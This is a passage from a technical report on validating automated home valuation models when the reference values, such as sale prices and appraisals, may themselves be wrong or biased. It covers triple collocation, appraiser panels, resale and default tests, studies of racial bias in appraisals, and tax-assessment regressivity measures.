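Malik and Manzoor suggest that a platform could hide its estimates for some homes and train the model only on those sales. The same sales would make a cleaner test set. The platform should choose the homes at random, because homes whose estimates are already hidden are not a random sample. Zillow hides some estimates at the request of owners or agents, and Fu and colleagues found that it was more likely to remove a Zestimate that was far from the list price. Removing such an estimate may stop an error from spreading, but if the accuracy figures cover only the estimates still on display, they omit some of the worst errors.

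Hiding estimates doesn't completely remove the model's influence, because buyers and sellers can look up the estimates of similar homes nearby. Malik and Manzoor also point out that people may not realize an estimate is missing by chance, and may infer something from its absence.

The alternative is to measure reliance and correct the published error for it. A platform could add small random errors to its estimates and measure how much sale prices move with them. Suppose it raises half the estimates by 2% and lowers the other half by 2%. If reliance is 15%, the two groups' prices would differ by only 0.6%. If prices vary by 14% for other reasons, the platform would need about 17,000 sales for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also be deliberately giving people wrong information about their homes, and Malik and Manzoor doubt that it could get away with this in the housing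 market.

An outside validator can't run either experiment on someone else's website, but can record the estimates before and after each algorithm update, as Fu and colleagues did. A lender that doesn't publish its AVM's estimates has an easier task, because buyers and sellers can't follow estimates they never see. The lender should still check whether its model's errors resemble the Zestimate's. If they do, sale prices that have moved toward the Zestimate will have moved toward the lender's estimates too.

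## Estimating error from several imperfect measures and from later outcomes

If an AVM estimate and a sale price differ by 8%, either could be wrong, even when neither has influenced the other. With a third measure of the same homes, a validator can estimate the typical size of each measure's errors, provided those errors are independent of one another.

### Triple collocation

Earth scientists often lack ground truth. A satellite, a buoy and a weather model give slightly different wind speeds for the same patch of sea, and none of them is exactly right. *Towards the True Near-Surface Wind Speed* (Stoffelen, 1998) introduced triple collocation, which estimates the size of each measure's errors from how much the three disagree.

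Suppose a validator has an AVM estimate, a blind appraisal and a sale price for each of several hundred homes. The validator calculates three differences for every home (preferably between logarithms, which are close to percentages and don't depend on the choice of denominator) and then the variance of each set of differences. The home's true value drops out of every difference. If the errors are independent, the variance of a difference is the sum of two error variances, so the AVM's two differences together contain its own variance twice and the other two variances once. Subtracting the variance of the third difference removes those two:

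AVM error variance = ½ × [var(AVM − appraisal) + var(AVM − price) − var(appraisal − price)]

Suppose the AVM's error is 6%, the appraisal's is 7% and the price's is 5%, so the error variances are 36, 49 and 25. The validator doesn't know these figures. He or she knows only the variance of the difference between each pair of measures, which is 85 for the AVM and appraisal, 61 for the AVM and price, and 74 for the appraisal and price. The AVM's error variance is half of 85 + 61 − 74, or 36, and its square root gives the 6% error. The same calculation with the measures swapped gives the other two errors.

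These estimates need a fair number of homes. *Structural and statistical properties of the collocation technique for error characterization* (Zwieback, Scipal and colleagues, 2012) shows that when the three errors are of similar size, the standard error of an estimated variance is about √(5/N) of that variance. That is 22% with 100 homes and 10% with 500. In the example, 100 homes would place the AVM's error between 4.5% and 7.2%, and 500 homes between 5.4% and 6.6%. Real sale prices usually have errors larger than 5%. With a price error of 14%, the validator would need about 1,600 homes to match the precision of 500 in the example, though the added noise would not bias the result.

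Valuation errors are often similar for homes in the same neighborhood, so the formula for the margin of error gives too small a margin. It is safer to redraw the sample many times, drawing whole neighborhoods rather than single homes, and measure how much the estimate varies.

The blind appraisals are the main expense. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little (2020), in *AVM versus Appraisal-Based Underwriting in Refinance Mortgages*, put the usual price of an appraisal at $300 to $400, so 500 of them would cost $150,000 to $200,000. Using the appraisals already in the lender's files would avoid this expense.

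### If the appraiser saw the price

The appraisals in the lender's files are not blind. Suppose the appraiser's errors are still 7% but now have a correlation of 0.8 with the errors in the price.

| | Blind appraisal | Appraiser saw the price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of AVM − appraisal | 85 | 85 |
| Variance of AVM − price | 61 | 61 |
| Variance of appraisal − price | 74 | 18 |
| Estimated AVM error | √36 = 6% | √64 = 8% |
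| Estimated appraisal error | √49 = 7% | √21 = 4.6% |
| Estimated price error | √25 = 5% | Impossible (variance of −3) |

The AVM now looks much worse than the appraiser, although it is actually better and hasn't changed. The covariance between the appraiser's errors and the price's errors is 0.8 × 7 × 5 = 28, which the formula adds to the AVM's error variance and subtracts from the other two.

A variance cannot be negative, so the −3 shows that the errors are not independent. Its standard error with 500 homes is about 1.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the estimate is negative only if the covariance is larger than the smaller of the two variances, which in this example requires a correlation above 0.71. At a correlation of 0.6, the three estimates would be 7.5% for the AVM, 5.3% for the appraisal and 2.0% for the price. All three would be wrong, although they are possible values.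 A validator might still notice that 2.0% is far too small for house prices. Zwieback and colleagues give a simulated case with no such clue. The true variances are 1, 3 and 3, the last two measures have a correlation of 0.33, and the formula returns 2 for all three.

If the validator can estimate the covariance from other evidence, such as blind repeats, they can correct for it by subtracting 28 from the AVM's 64 to get back to 36.

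Correlation between the AVM and one of the other measures is more dangerous to a lender, because it makes the AVM look more accurate than it is. If the AVM's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of a blind appraiser, perhaps because both rely on the same recent sales, the estimated errors are 3.9% for the AVM, 5.3% for the appraisal and 6.8% for the price. The AVM appears to be the most accurate of the three, and the lender could not detect the problem from these estimates.

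### Errors that all the measures share

Zwieback and colleagues illustrate the limit of the method with five sensors that always agree. The data would be identical whether the sensors were all perfect or all made the same error every time. Similarly, if buyers in one town overbid by 5% all spring, and the appraiser and the AVM both work from those sales, the 5% cancels out of all three differences.

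So the validator has to know how each measure came about. Vandal, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields*, used triple collocation to compare a new satellite method for measuring wind with the standard satellite product and with weather balloons. The new method was better by about 0.5 meters per second in the infrared bands that track water vapor, and worse in another band. They also had ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, but noted that it is not independent because it takes in both the balloon readings and the standard product. An appraisal written after reading the contract has the same defect. (Their own method may not be entirely free of it, since they tuned it on balloon readings from other months.)

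Measures can share errors even when none was copied from another. Balasubramaniam and Ruf (2025), in *The Impact on Triple/N-Way Collocation-Based Validation of Remote Sensing Products*, matched about 2 million wind measurements from three satellite systems that work on different physical principles, and found correlated errors in every pair. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because they measured each system's error against the same weather model, whose own error was therefore included each time. They also suggest that developers may have trained the satellites' algorithms on the same reference data, as rival AVM vendors do when they all train on the same county sales. In their simulations, correlated errors made the error estimates badly wrong or caused the calculation to fail. Moderate biases and the distribution of the true values hardly affected the estimates, so validators needn't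 worry much that house prices aren't normally distributed.

A fourth measure allows a partial check. Suppose the validator has estimates from two vendors, A and B, and suspects that they share errors. The covariance of those errors is the average, over all homes, of

(A − appraisal) × (B − price)

once the validator has subtracted the mean from each difference. Swapping the appraisal and the price gives a second estimate. If the two disagree by more than chance, some other pair must share errors too. Agreement is less conclusive, because if both vendors share errors with the appraiser to the same degree, the two estimates will match and both will be too low.

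### Panels of appraisers

A validator who can't trust prices, or has none, can have several people value each home without seeing each other's figures. The average of their values is a better reference than any single one, but how much better depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If one appraiser's error is *s* and the errors of any two have a correlation of *c*, then

error of the average of n appraisers = s × √[c + (1 − c) ÷ n]

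The repeat appraisals of foreclosed homes suggested a typical error of about 12%. Starting from that figure:

| Appraisers per home | Error of the average if independent | If correlation is 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 6.0% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 7.3% |

With a correlation of 0.3, no panel can get below 6.6%, however large it is.

Two appraisals per home are enough to measure the AVM's error, since they form a triple with the AVM's valuation. The formula then reduces to the average of (AVM − first appraisal) × (AVM − second appraisal), again with the means removed. If the AVM is 5% above one appraisal and 3% above the other, the product is positive and raises the error estimate. If it is 5% above one and 3% below the other, the product is negative and lowers the estimate, because the appraisers disagree with each other. This works for homes that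 have never sold. Errors that only the two appraisers share make the AVM look worse than it is, while errors common to all three disappear from the estimate.

Panels don't have to consist of licensed appraisers. Koch and Thaler (2024), in *Enhancing the Validation of Automated Valuation Models*, had pairs of students value about 250 homes a year for three years. All 30 students had some training in valuation, and about half already worked in real estate. The homes came from loan approvals, so each also had an AVM value and a transaction price. Initial results suggested that the average of the two students' values is a better check on an AVM than the usual ones, a single appraiser or the price alone. This is encouraging, but before recommending student panels to a lender, one would want to know how correlated the two students' errors are. Koch and Thaler's design could be used to estimate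 this, because it has four measures of every home: two student values, the AVM value and the price.

Lay panels may be most useful for judging a home's condition, which AVMs often miss. Koch, Seiler and Thaler (2025), in *Using the Wisdom of the Crowd to Improve the Condition Assessment*, found that a group of people outside real estate, working only from photographs, classified the condition of homes more accurately than an expert did.

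### Checks that need no sale

A tax office with 100,000 homes can't pay for two appraisals of each, but it can run a second model on all of them. *Model-to-model validation* (Hermans, Kathmann and Kuijper, 2022) describes how to do this with the "validation models" that vendors in the Netherlands had begun to sell. The second model must first pass the ordinary tests against sale prices. The office then divides the first model's value by the second model's for every home, sold or not, and investigates any home whose ratio is below 0.85 or above 1.15. Mapping the ratios shows whether the disagreements cluster in particular streets. For sold homes, the comparison can also expose sales chasing. If the office's value exactly equals the sale price and the second model's value is far from it, somebody may have copied the price.

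Agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is accurate. Suppose each has a typical error of 6%, and the errors have a correlation of 0.8 because both models learned from the same sales. Their values will typically differ by only 3.8%. A validator who assumed the errors were independent would conclude that each model is off by only 2.7% and that hardly any homes fall outside the 15% limits. The comparison is more useful for deciding which homes appraisers should visit. They should also visit a random sample of homes on which the models agree, because otherwise errors shared by both models will go undetected.

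In *Appraisal Accuracy and Confidence Scoring*, an article from an AVM vendor, Sklarz and Miller (2017) propose judging an appraisal's precision by the spread of its adjusted comparables. If these have a standard deviation of 10%, they argue, the value should be within 16.5% of the appraisal nine times out of ten. The invented house's three adjusted comparables have a standard deviation of only 1.5%, so this method would give a range of roughly $405,000 to $425,000 around its $415,000 appraisal, which excludes the market value of $402,000. Comparables can agree closely because the appraiser adjusted them until they did, and Sklarz and Miller expect appraisers to narrow the spread once clients start looking at it.

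### Later sale prices

Some homes that had no sale price when they were valued will sell later. Suppose a model valued a house at $380,000 when its owner refinanced in 2023, and the owner sells it in 2026 for $430,000. If local prices rose 10% in between, the later price corresponds to about $391,000 in 2023, and the model's valuation was 2.8% too low.

One such figure means little, but the average over many homes can reveal a bias. If prices vary by 14% and the model's own error is 6%, about 450 resales give an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of 2%. More resales don't correct an error in the price index. If the index overstates growth by 2%, every back-dated price is about 2% too low and the model seems to overvalue homes by that much. Renovation has the opposite effect, and it may be common in this group because owners often refinance to pay for it.

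Krivorotov and Lacour-Little describe a study by Shi and Zhang that applied this idea to refinancing appraisals. The study compared the appraisals with later sale prices of the same homes and found that, after the 2009 reforms, the upward bias fell for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac relative to other loans.

Sklarz and Miller report a test that compared AVMs with appraisals of several thousand homes. A large relocation company had the homes appraised between 2009 and 2011, before listing them, so the appraisers had no contract price to see. The AVMs were closer to the eventual sale prices on average. The AVM vendor had an obvious interest in that result, but the relocation company used the appraisals to set its list prices, which should have pulled the sale prices toward the appraisals and made the appraisers look better. The comparison is fair only if both valuations date from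 the same time, since an older one would look too high in a falling market.

### Rural homes

Rural appraisers have few comparable sales, so lenders have particular reason to want an alternative to appraisals in rural areas. Bogin and Shui (2019), in *Appraisal Accuracy and Automated Valuation Models in Rural Areas*, studied 420,370 appraisals of rural homes for purchase loans from late 2012 to early 2016. About 25% were more than 5% above the contract price, compared with 12.7% in urban areas.

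Bogin and Shui read this as a sign of greater upward bias in rural appraisals, but larger random errors would have a similar effect. If the differences between appraisal and contract price followed a bell curve centered on zero, standard deviations of 4.4% in urban areas and 7.4% in rural areas would produce almost exactly these two shares. Since appraisers raise low values to the contract price but don't lower high ones, larger random errors in rural areas would appear mainly as appraisals above that price.

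They then fitted several AVMs to a random 80% of the rural homes and predicted the sale prices of the other 84,154. The best, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, explained 72% of the variation in log prices, compared with 68% for an ordinary hedonic equation. Its typical error was 0.297 in log price, equivalent to predicting about 35% too high or 26% too low.

These results are weak for a replacement, and there are reasons to think a lender would do worse. The homes' features came from the appraisers' reports, which a lender would no longer have if it stopped ordering appraisals. With only basic features of the kind found in public records, the random forest's error rose to 0.404 and it explained 49% of the variation. Appraisers who know the contract price also tend to rate a home's condition more generously, so some inputs may have carried information about the price the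 model had to predict. Because Bogin and Shui split the data at random rather than by date, the models could also learn from sales that took place after the ones they were predicting.

When Bogin and Shui added one urban home to the training data for every two rural ones, the random forest's share of explained variation on the same rural test homes rose from 72% to 90%, while the other models got slightly worse. They attribute the improvement to the larger sample. A validator who saw such a jump should first check for leakage by making sure that none of the test homes were also in the training data.

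The paper's practical advice is dated. It suggests using the simpler hedonic equation when computing power is short, because the random forest needed more than 48 hours on a dual-core machine with 8 gigabytes of memory. More importantly, a lender can't learn from a test against sale prices which valuation would have protected it better.

### Mortgage default

Two people each borrow $320,000, or 80% of the appraised value, against homes appraised at $400,000. One home is really worth $400,000 and the other $360,000, so the second loan is 89% of the home's value. If the second borrower loses a job and prices have dipped, selling the home may not pay off the loan, and default becomes more likely. A lender can therefore use old loans to test whether the appraisal or the AVM estimate would have better predicted which borrowers stopped paying. Both valuations were made before this outcome, so neither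 could have used it.

For purchase loans, Calem and colleagues found that AVM estimates predicted default better than appraisals did. The advantage was clearest at the loan thresholds, where appraisers are most inclined to reach the contract price. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little ran a similar comparison for refinancing, using a dataset of 9 million appraisals from 2013 to 2017. They counted a loan as bad if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within two years. Given one bad loan and one good loan picked at random, their model assigns the bad one the higher risk 84.1% of the time using appraisals and 83.8% of the time using AVM estimates. They conclude that the bias in the appraisals and the noise in the AVM roughly cancel out.

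The two results are compatible, because appraisers have no contract price to follow when an owner refinances. About 7.5% of these refinance appraisals exactly matched the owner's estimate, which the appraiser was not supposed to know. A much larger share of purchase appraisals exactly match the contract price.

However, a near tie in such a test is weak evidence that the two valuations are equally accurate. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little's model also includes the borrower's credit score, debts and income, which account for much of its ability to separate good loans from bad. The test also can't detect a uniform bias, because if every appraisal were 5% too high, the loans would still be in the same order of risk.

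Liu and McManus (2020), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Home Appraisals Using Refinance Transactions*, estimate appraisal error from data on mortgage defaults. Automated valuation models (AVMs) often provide an estimated standard error for each home. When that standard error is small, the AVM should predict default better than the appraisal, and when it is large, the appraisal should predict better. Where the two predict equally well, the appraisal's error must be about the same as the AVM's. Liu and McManus estimate that the error of refinance appraisals was about 19% before the 2009 reforms and about 12% afterward. The method depends on the AVM's standard errors being right, and some of the improvement may be due to calmer markets after the crisis rather than the reforms.

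Default has causes other than inflated valuations, which can mislead a validator. Agarwal, Ben-David and Yao (2015), in *Collateral Valuation and Borrower Financial Constraints*, found that mortgages with inflated valuations defaulted more often. But they point out that borrowers short of money have the most to gain from an inflated valuation and would default more often even if their homes were valued correctly. In a rising market, borrowers in trouble can sell at a profit instead of defaulting, so even a badly inflated valuation doesn't show up as a default.

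Default data are also little help in detecting values that were too low, because the borrower may have received a smaller loan or none. They also take a long time to collect, and the vendor has probably replaced the model by the time the loans are old enough for defaults to show up. The validator needs many loans too. If 1% of loans on correctly valued homes default and 1.3% of loans on overvalued homes do, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 20,000 loans in each group.

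### Which method fits which data

| What the validator has | What to do with it | What it gives | What could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen AVM estimates, blind appraisals and sale prices for 500 or more of the same homes | Triple collocation | The size of each measure's errors | Appraisers or buyers who saw one of the other figures |
| The same, plus a second vendor's estimates | Collocation with four measures | Also the covariance of the two vendors' errors | Both vendors sharing errors with the appraiser |
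| No sale prices, but money for two blind appraisals per home | Triple collocation of the AVM and the two appraisers | The AVM's error on unsold homes | Appraisers who use the same comparables |
| No sale prices and little money | A second model, then appraisals where the two disagree and at a random sample of other homes | A list of suspect homes and areas | Models trained on the same sales |
| Old valuations of homes that have since sold | Later prices, adjusted to the valuation date | The average bias | An inaccurate price index; renovation |
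| Tens of thousands of old loans with payment records | Comparison of how well each valuation predicts default | Which valuation ranks risky loans better | Needy borrowers; rising prices |
| Only the AVM and one reference | The sensitivity table for reference error | How wrong the reference would have to be to change the conclusion | An overconfident guess at the reference error |

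## Testing for bias between groups when the reference may share it

A model with a small average error can still value homes too low in some neighborhoods. The test for this is to compare the model's errors between groups, but the comparison fails if the reference is biased against one of them.

Suppose a mostly white neighborhood and a mostly Black one have identical homes, each worth $400,000, but the reference values in the Black neighborhood are 10% too low.

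| | White neighborhood | Black neighborhood | Measured error in Black neighborhood | True error there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | $400,000 | $360,000 | | −10% |
| Model that repeats the reference | $400,000 | $360,000 | 0% | −10% |
| Model that is always right | $400,000 | $400,000 | +11% | 0% |

The model that undervalues every home in the Black neighborhood shows no bias at all, while the accurate model appears to overvalue those homes by 11%. As with an overall bias, the validator sees only a difference, however many homes are in the test:

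measured gap between groups = model's gap − reference's gap

The American dispute over race and home values mixes three questions that need different references: whether appraisals follow prices equally closely for all groups, whether AVMs make larger errors for some groups, and whether discrimination lowers prices themselves. The answer can be yes to any one of these and no to the other two.

### Purchase appraisals against contract prices

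Freddie Mac (2021) compared 12 million purchase appraisals from 2015 to 2020 with the contract prices. The appraisal was below the contract price for 12.5% of homes in majority-Black census tracts (small areas researchers treat as neighborhoods) and 7.4% in majority-white ones. NHPR's *Black And Latino Homeowners Are About Twice As Likely As Whites* (2021) gives 15.4% for Latino tracts. Many of the appraisers who worked in both kinds of area showed a gap, so a few bad appraisers can't explain the overall difference.

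Neighborhoods can have more low appraisals without having lower appraisals on average. Appraisers tend to raise slightly low estimates to the contract price, so only much lower estimates end up as low appraisals. If appraisers' estimates followed a bell curve centered on the contract price in both kinds of neighborhood, a spread 26% wider in Black neighborhoods would produce the whole difference between 7.4% and 12.5%. A validator can check for a wider spread by also counting appraisals far above the contract price, which would be more common too.

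Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues (2024), in *Home Purchase Appraisals in Minority Neighborhoods*, used appraisals from 2015 to 2019, including those for applications that never became loans. Low appraisals were 66% more common in a tract where half the residents were Black than in one with no Black residents. The difference was still at least 23% after the researchers accounted for the home, the comparables, the neighborhood, the local market and the individual appraiser.

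Appraisers may also react to recent changes in a neighborhood that no dataset records. To exclude these, the researchers used only the part of today's racial makeup that the 1970 census predicts, assuming that such changes are unrelated to who lived there in 1970. The estimate fell to 13%, or 1.1 percentage points. It largely disappeared when the appraiser had worked in the neighborhood before or when many appraisals had recently taken place there. The researchers think appraisers use race as a stand-in for information they lack. Larger random errors would also fit these results if homes in Black neighborhoods are harder for an outsider to value.

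*Mind the Appraisal Gap* (Jackson, 2024) subtracted seller concessions from the contract price, because an appraiser who rightly leaves out a concession would otherwise seem to have undervalued the home. Low appraisals were still 65% more common in majority-minority tracts. Within those tracts, minority buyers were nearly twice as likely as white buyers to receive a low appraisal. Elsewhere, Black and Hispanic buyers were less likely to receive one than white buyers of similar homes. Uniform prejudice against minority buyers would not produce that pattern. Jackson, an economist at a federal bank regulator, warns against reading the gaps as evidence of discrimination.

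All three studies treat the contract price as correct. Peter (2022), writing for the Housing Center of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, disputes this in *Faulty Evidence and Misdiagnosed Solutions*, arguing that a low appraisal is often a warning to an inexperienced buyer who is about to overpay. In AEI's data, differences in buyers' finances and borrowing explained about 85% of the gap for Black tracts and 29% for Latino tracts. With all the controls, the gap disappeared for Black tracts and halved for Latino tracts.

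Brookings' *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods* replies that the contract price is more likely to be right than the appraisal, because Freddie Mac's economists found no meaningful racial difference in what people paid for recently sold homes of the same quality. But that finding is about average prices, and only about one contract in ten gets a low appraisal. Buyers in Black neighborhoods could pay fair prices on average and still overpay badly more often. Later resales would be a better test. If homes with low appraisals later resold for their first contract price, adjusted for market growth, the appraisals were too low.

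### Refinance appraisals against model values

A refinance has no contract price, and the owner usually meets the appraiser. In *Appraising the Appraisal*, Williamson and Palim (2022) compared 1.8 million refinance appraisals from 2019 and 2020 with values from two AVMs belonging to Fannie Mae, their employer. The table gives the median difference between the appraisal and each AVM's value.

| Owner and neighborhood | Against AVM 1 | Against AVM 2 |
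| --- | --- | --- |
| Black owner, majority-white | −0.58% | −0.39% |
| White owner, majority-white | +0.42% | +0.65% |
| Black owner, majority-Black | −0.25% | −0.63% |
| White owner, majority-Black | +1.84% | +0.63% |

In majority-Black neighborhoods, the gap between white and Black owners is 2.1 percentage points with one AVM and 1.3 with the other. The gap comes mostly from high appraisals. In these neighborhoods, 23% of white owners' appraisals were at least 10% above the AVM, compared with 13% of Black owners'. Appraisals at least 10% below the AVM were about equally common in all four groups, at 12% to 14%.

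Fannie Mae built the AVMs from a database of more than 54 million appraisals, so they may not be the neutral benchmarks Williamson and Palim call them. If appraisers had undervalued homes in Black neighborhoods by 10% for years, both models would probably have learned to do the same, and the medians would be about the same as they are now. The comparison between Black and white owners within a neighborhood is more reliable, since a bias against the whole neighborhood cancels out.

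The gap could still reflect differences between the homes. White owners in majority-Black neighborhoods may live on gentrifying blocks or have renovated more, and Williamson and Palim raise gentrification as a possible explanation. Guo (2025) likewise concludes that unobserved housing quality matters in studies of racial valuation gaps. The choice of comparables may also explain some of the high values. In a later sample of overvalued appraisals from majority-Black neighborhoods, Fannie Mae's software identified comparables from outside the immediate area as the cause in 16.5% of white owners' cases and 8.6% of Black owners'.

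One study's findings changed between versions. The abstract of an early draft, reprinted in Public Citizen's *Study finds borrower race does not affect appraiser valuation*, reports no large, systematic difference between Black- and white-owned homes in the ratio of appraisals to AVM estimates. Peter cited that draft to support AEI's study of 240,000 refinance loans, which found racial bias uncommon. A later summary, *Do Appraiser and Borrower Race Affect Mortgage Collateral Valuation?* by Ambrose, Conklin and colleagues, corrects the benchmark for property qualities that the AVM may overlook or misprice. Relative to this corrected benchmark, appraisals of minority-owned homes were 1.8 to 4.2 percentage points lower. For Black owners, the gap was almost the same whether the appraiser was white (4.2 points) or Black (4.1).

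These were more than 220,000 loans that New Century refinanced between 2000 and 2007, when many appraisals were probably inflated. Part of the gap could therefore exist because appraisers inflated the values of Black owners' homes less, rather than because they valued those homes below market value. A lower appraisal still hurts the owner by reducing how much he or she can borrow.

Gender is another grouping to test besides race. Bosshardt, Kedia and Zhang studied gender disparities in refinance appraisals and suggest that the disparities could be part of why women are slow to refinance.

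### Changing only the apparent owner

Unrecorded differences in quality can't explain a gap between two appraisals of the same house. *Faulty Foundations* (Lilien, 2022) describes seven paired tests that the fair-lending group NCRC ran in the Baltimore area on homes owned by couples with one Black and one white partner. The Black partner met one appraiser and the white partner met another, each after removing photographs and objects that pointed to the other's race.

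In six tests, both partners received an appraisal. The white partners' appraisals totaled $2,418,000 and the Black partners' $2,377,000, a difference of 1.7%. On two homes, the white partner's appraisal was higher by $40,000 and $46,000. On the other four combined, the Black partners' appraisals were $45,000 higher. The same appraiser valued both of those first two homes, giving the lower value on one after meeting a Black owner and the higher value on the other after meeting a white owner. This may reflect the appraiser's bias or coincidence.

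Two honest appraisers often disagree by more than these gaps. In Fannie Mae's repeat appraisals of foreclosed homes, the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of about 17%. With that spread, six pairs give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and it would take nearly 800 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.7% gap. If ordinary homes had half that spread, it would still take about 200. The tests provide stronger evidence about service. One appraiser never delivered the report to a Black owner. Another took nearly 11 weeks to deliver one, but only 17 days for a white owner in a later test.

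Single cases are even weaker evidence. A Black couple in Baltimore, Nathan Connolly and Shani Mott, received an appraisal of $472,000, and then one of $750,000 when a white colleague presented the house. In 2025 a federal court dismissed their discrimination claims, according to an article in City Journal, whose author works at AEI and was an expert witness for the defense. The article proposes judging appraisals by the home's previous sale price plus local growth. The couple had paid $436,500 after concessions in 2017, and the area had since appreciated by 12–14%, which gives a value of $489,000 to $498,000. The first appraisal is 3–5% below these values and the second is more than 50% above them. By this check, the $750,000 appraisal looks like the outlier, but the check ignores renovation and would carry over any discount in the 2017 price.

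A convincing paired test would use a few hundred homes, appraisers chosen at random, and a coin toss to decide which appraiser meets which apparent owner. Even that test would measure only how appraisers respond to the owner. If both appraisers undervalue a home by 10% because of its neighborhood, their values agree and the test does not detect the undervaluation.

Abell Foundation's *Evidence of Racial Bias in Home Appraisals in the Baltimore Metropolitan Area* (2025) separates these two kinds of bias and notes that public appraisal data can reveal only the neighborhood kind. It finds signs of systematic undervaluation in predominantly Black communities, and The Baltimore Banner reports that the study found some improvement between 2018 and 2022. In Philadelphia, Reinvestment Fund (2025) found that lenders were more likely to deny refinancing because of collateral if the owner was Black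 or the neighborhood was predominantly Black. A refusal harms the owner, but without an independent measure of the home's value, nobody can tell whether the appraisal behind it was wrong.

### Whether prices themselves are too low

If buyers pay less for homes in Black neighborhoods because of who lives there, the discount is in the contract price, in the comparables and in any AVM trained on sales. A 2018 Brookings study by Perry, Rothwell and Harshbarger looked for this discount by comparing similar homes across neighborhoods. Median home values in majority-Black tracts were 55% lower than in white ones. After the researchers adjusted for the age and size of homes, school test scores, commuting and other features, a 23% gap remained, or about $48,000 per home. The study used list prices and owners' own estimates, as Jackson notes, so it is evidence about the market as a whole, although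 Lilien describes it as a comparison of appraisals.

AEI reran the analysis with the same 23 controls plus the neighborhood's average credit score. Peter reports that the gap went from −21.8% to +0.3%. Brookings objects that outsiders can't inspect the formula behind the score. When Brookings replaced the score with other measures of income, education, wealth and borrowing, the gap was between 15% and 29%. Brookings also compared Black neighborhoods with Latino ones, since the two groups have similar incomes and education. After it adjusted for both, the gap was 23% in Black neighborhoods and 3% in Latino ones.

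The disagreement is mainly over what a credit score represents, and the same data fit two explanations. Credit scores may stand for things that buyers care about and the other controls miss, such as how well the neighbors maintain their homes. Leaving them out would then exaggerate discrimination. Or discrimination may have reduced residents' home equity, making it harder for them to keep up with debts. Low scores would then be partly a result of discrimination, and controlling for them would remove some of the effect the study is trying to measure.

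Peter also cites research finding that minority-owned homes appreciate as fast as others unless the owner sells in financial distress. This can't show whether the homes are undervalued, because a home that sells at a 23% discount in both 2010 and 2020 has still appreciated as fast as other homes.

Suppose the invented house with a market value of $402,000 stood in a majority-Black neighborhood. Its value without discrimination would be about $401,000 by AEI's estimate and $522,000 by Brookings'. An accuracy test can't show which estimate is right. A validator who reports that a model is unbiased should therefore say whether that means relative to today's prices or to prices without discrimination.

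### AVM errors by neighborhood

Most tests of AVMs use sale prices as the reference and check whether errors are larger for some groups. Brown and Engler describe two Urban Institute studies of Atlanta, Memphis and Washington, D.C., which found that the AVM's percentage errors were about twice as large in majority-Black neighborhoods as in majority-white ones. HouseCanary criticized the studies, but Brown and Engler consider them the best public evidence. They add that AVM errors are split more evenly between too high and too low than those of appraisers, who mostly undervalue homes in Black neighborhoods.

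A gap in percentage errors between groups can have causes outside the model. A $20,000 error is 5% of a $400,000 home but 10% of a $200,000 one. Noisier sale prices can also raise the measured error in one neighborhood, as they do in Baltimore compared with Rochester. To find how much of the gap comes from the model, the validator can estimate the model's errors and the sale price's errors separately in each group, using triple collocation if there are enough blind appraisals.

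Newer work has the same problem with references. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *Machine Learning Fairness in House Price Prediction*, trained six types of model on 232,057 San Antonio homes to predict the yearly change in value, and treated the tax office's valuations as the true values. They found little bias in the valuations and varying amounts in the models' predictions. The random forest was the most biased when they grouped neighborhoods by both race and ethnicity.

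One of the study's measures, separation, tests whether predictions are unrelated to race among homes with the same true outcome, defined here as the change in the tax office's valuation. If the office always undervalues a neighborhood by 10%, the undervaluation doesn't affect the percentage changes there. The study can therefore detect bias that a model adds to the valuations, but not bias they already contain. Its remedy, training the models under a fairness constraint, can't correct that existing bias either. The constraint improved the median separation score by about 6% and independence, which tests whether predictions are unrelated to race overall, by about 23%.

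*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* added census data on neighborhoods, such as income and education but not race, to models of property tax assessments. Estimated values fell on average in areas where more than about 30% of residents were Black and rose elsewhere. Accuracy against sale prices improved everywhere, slightly more in predominantly Black areas. A lower estimate means a lower property tax bill, but the same change in a lender's model would reduce what those owners could borrow. A validator needs to know whether estimates that are too high or too low cause harm before calling a change fair.

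### Measuring regressivity

Tax offices usually test for bias between cheaper and more expensive homes, which requires no data on owners. They look for regressivity, in which cheaper homes are valued at a higher share of their price, so their owners pay too much of the tax. Measures of regressivity start from the assessment ratio. *Fair Property Tax* sets out the main ones, along with the ranges that the International Association of Assessing Officers has adopted or proposed.

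| Measure | Calculation | Sign of regressivity | Reference range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price-related differential (PRD) | Average ratio ÷ (total of estimates ÷ total of prices) | Above 1 | 0.98 to 1.03 |
| Price-related bias (PRB) | Slope of a line through the ratios; the proportional change in the ratio when value doubles | Negative | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Vertical equity indicator (VEI) | In large samples, median ratio of the most valuable tenth of homes minus that of the least valuable tenth, as a percentage of the overall median | Negative | −10% to 10% (proposed in 2026) |

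The five invented homes from the earlier accuracy example have ratios of 0.97, 1.06, 0.98, 0.92 and 1.20, which average 1.025. The estimates total $1,680,000 and the sale prices $1,710,000, a ratio of 0.982. Dividing 1.025 by 0.982 gives a PRD of 1.04, which is outside the range. The PRB is −0.13, which means the ratio falls by about 13% each time value doubles. If the validator uses the appraisals as the reference instead of the sale prices, the same five estimates have a PRD of 1.025, which is within the range.

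### Regressivity that comes from noise

Noise in sale prices can make even perfect assessments look regressive, because homes that happen to sell cheaply seem overvalued. The size of this effect is easiest to calculate for another common measure, the slope of the log ratio against the log price. Let *v* be the log of a home's true value and *u* the noise in its price. The log price is *v* + *u*. If the assessment is perfect, its log is *v*, so the log ratio is *v* − (*v* + *u*), or −*u*. When noise is unrelated to value, the slope is

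slope = −variance of u ÷ (variance of v + variance of u)

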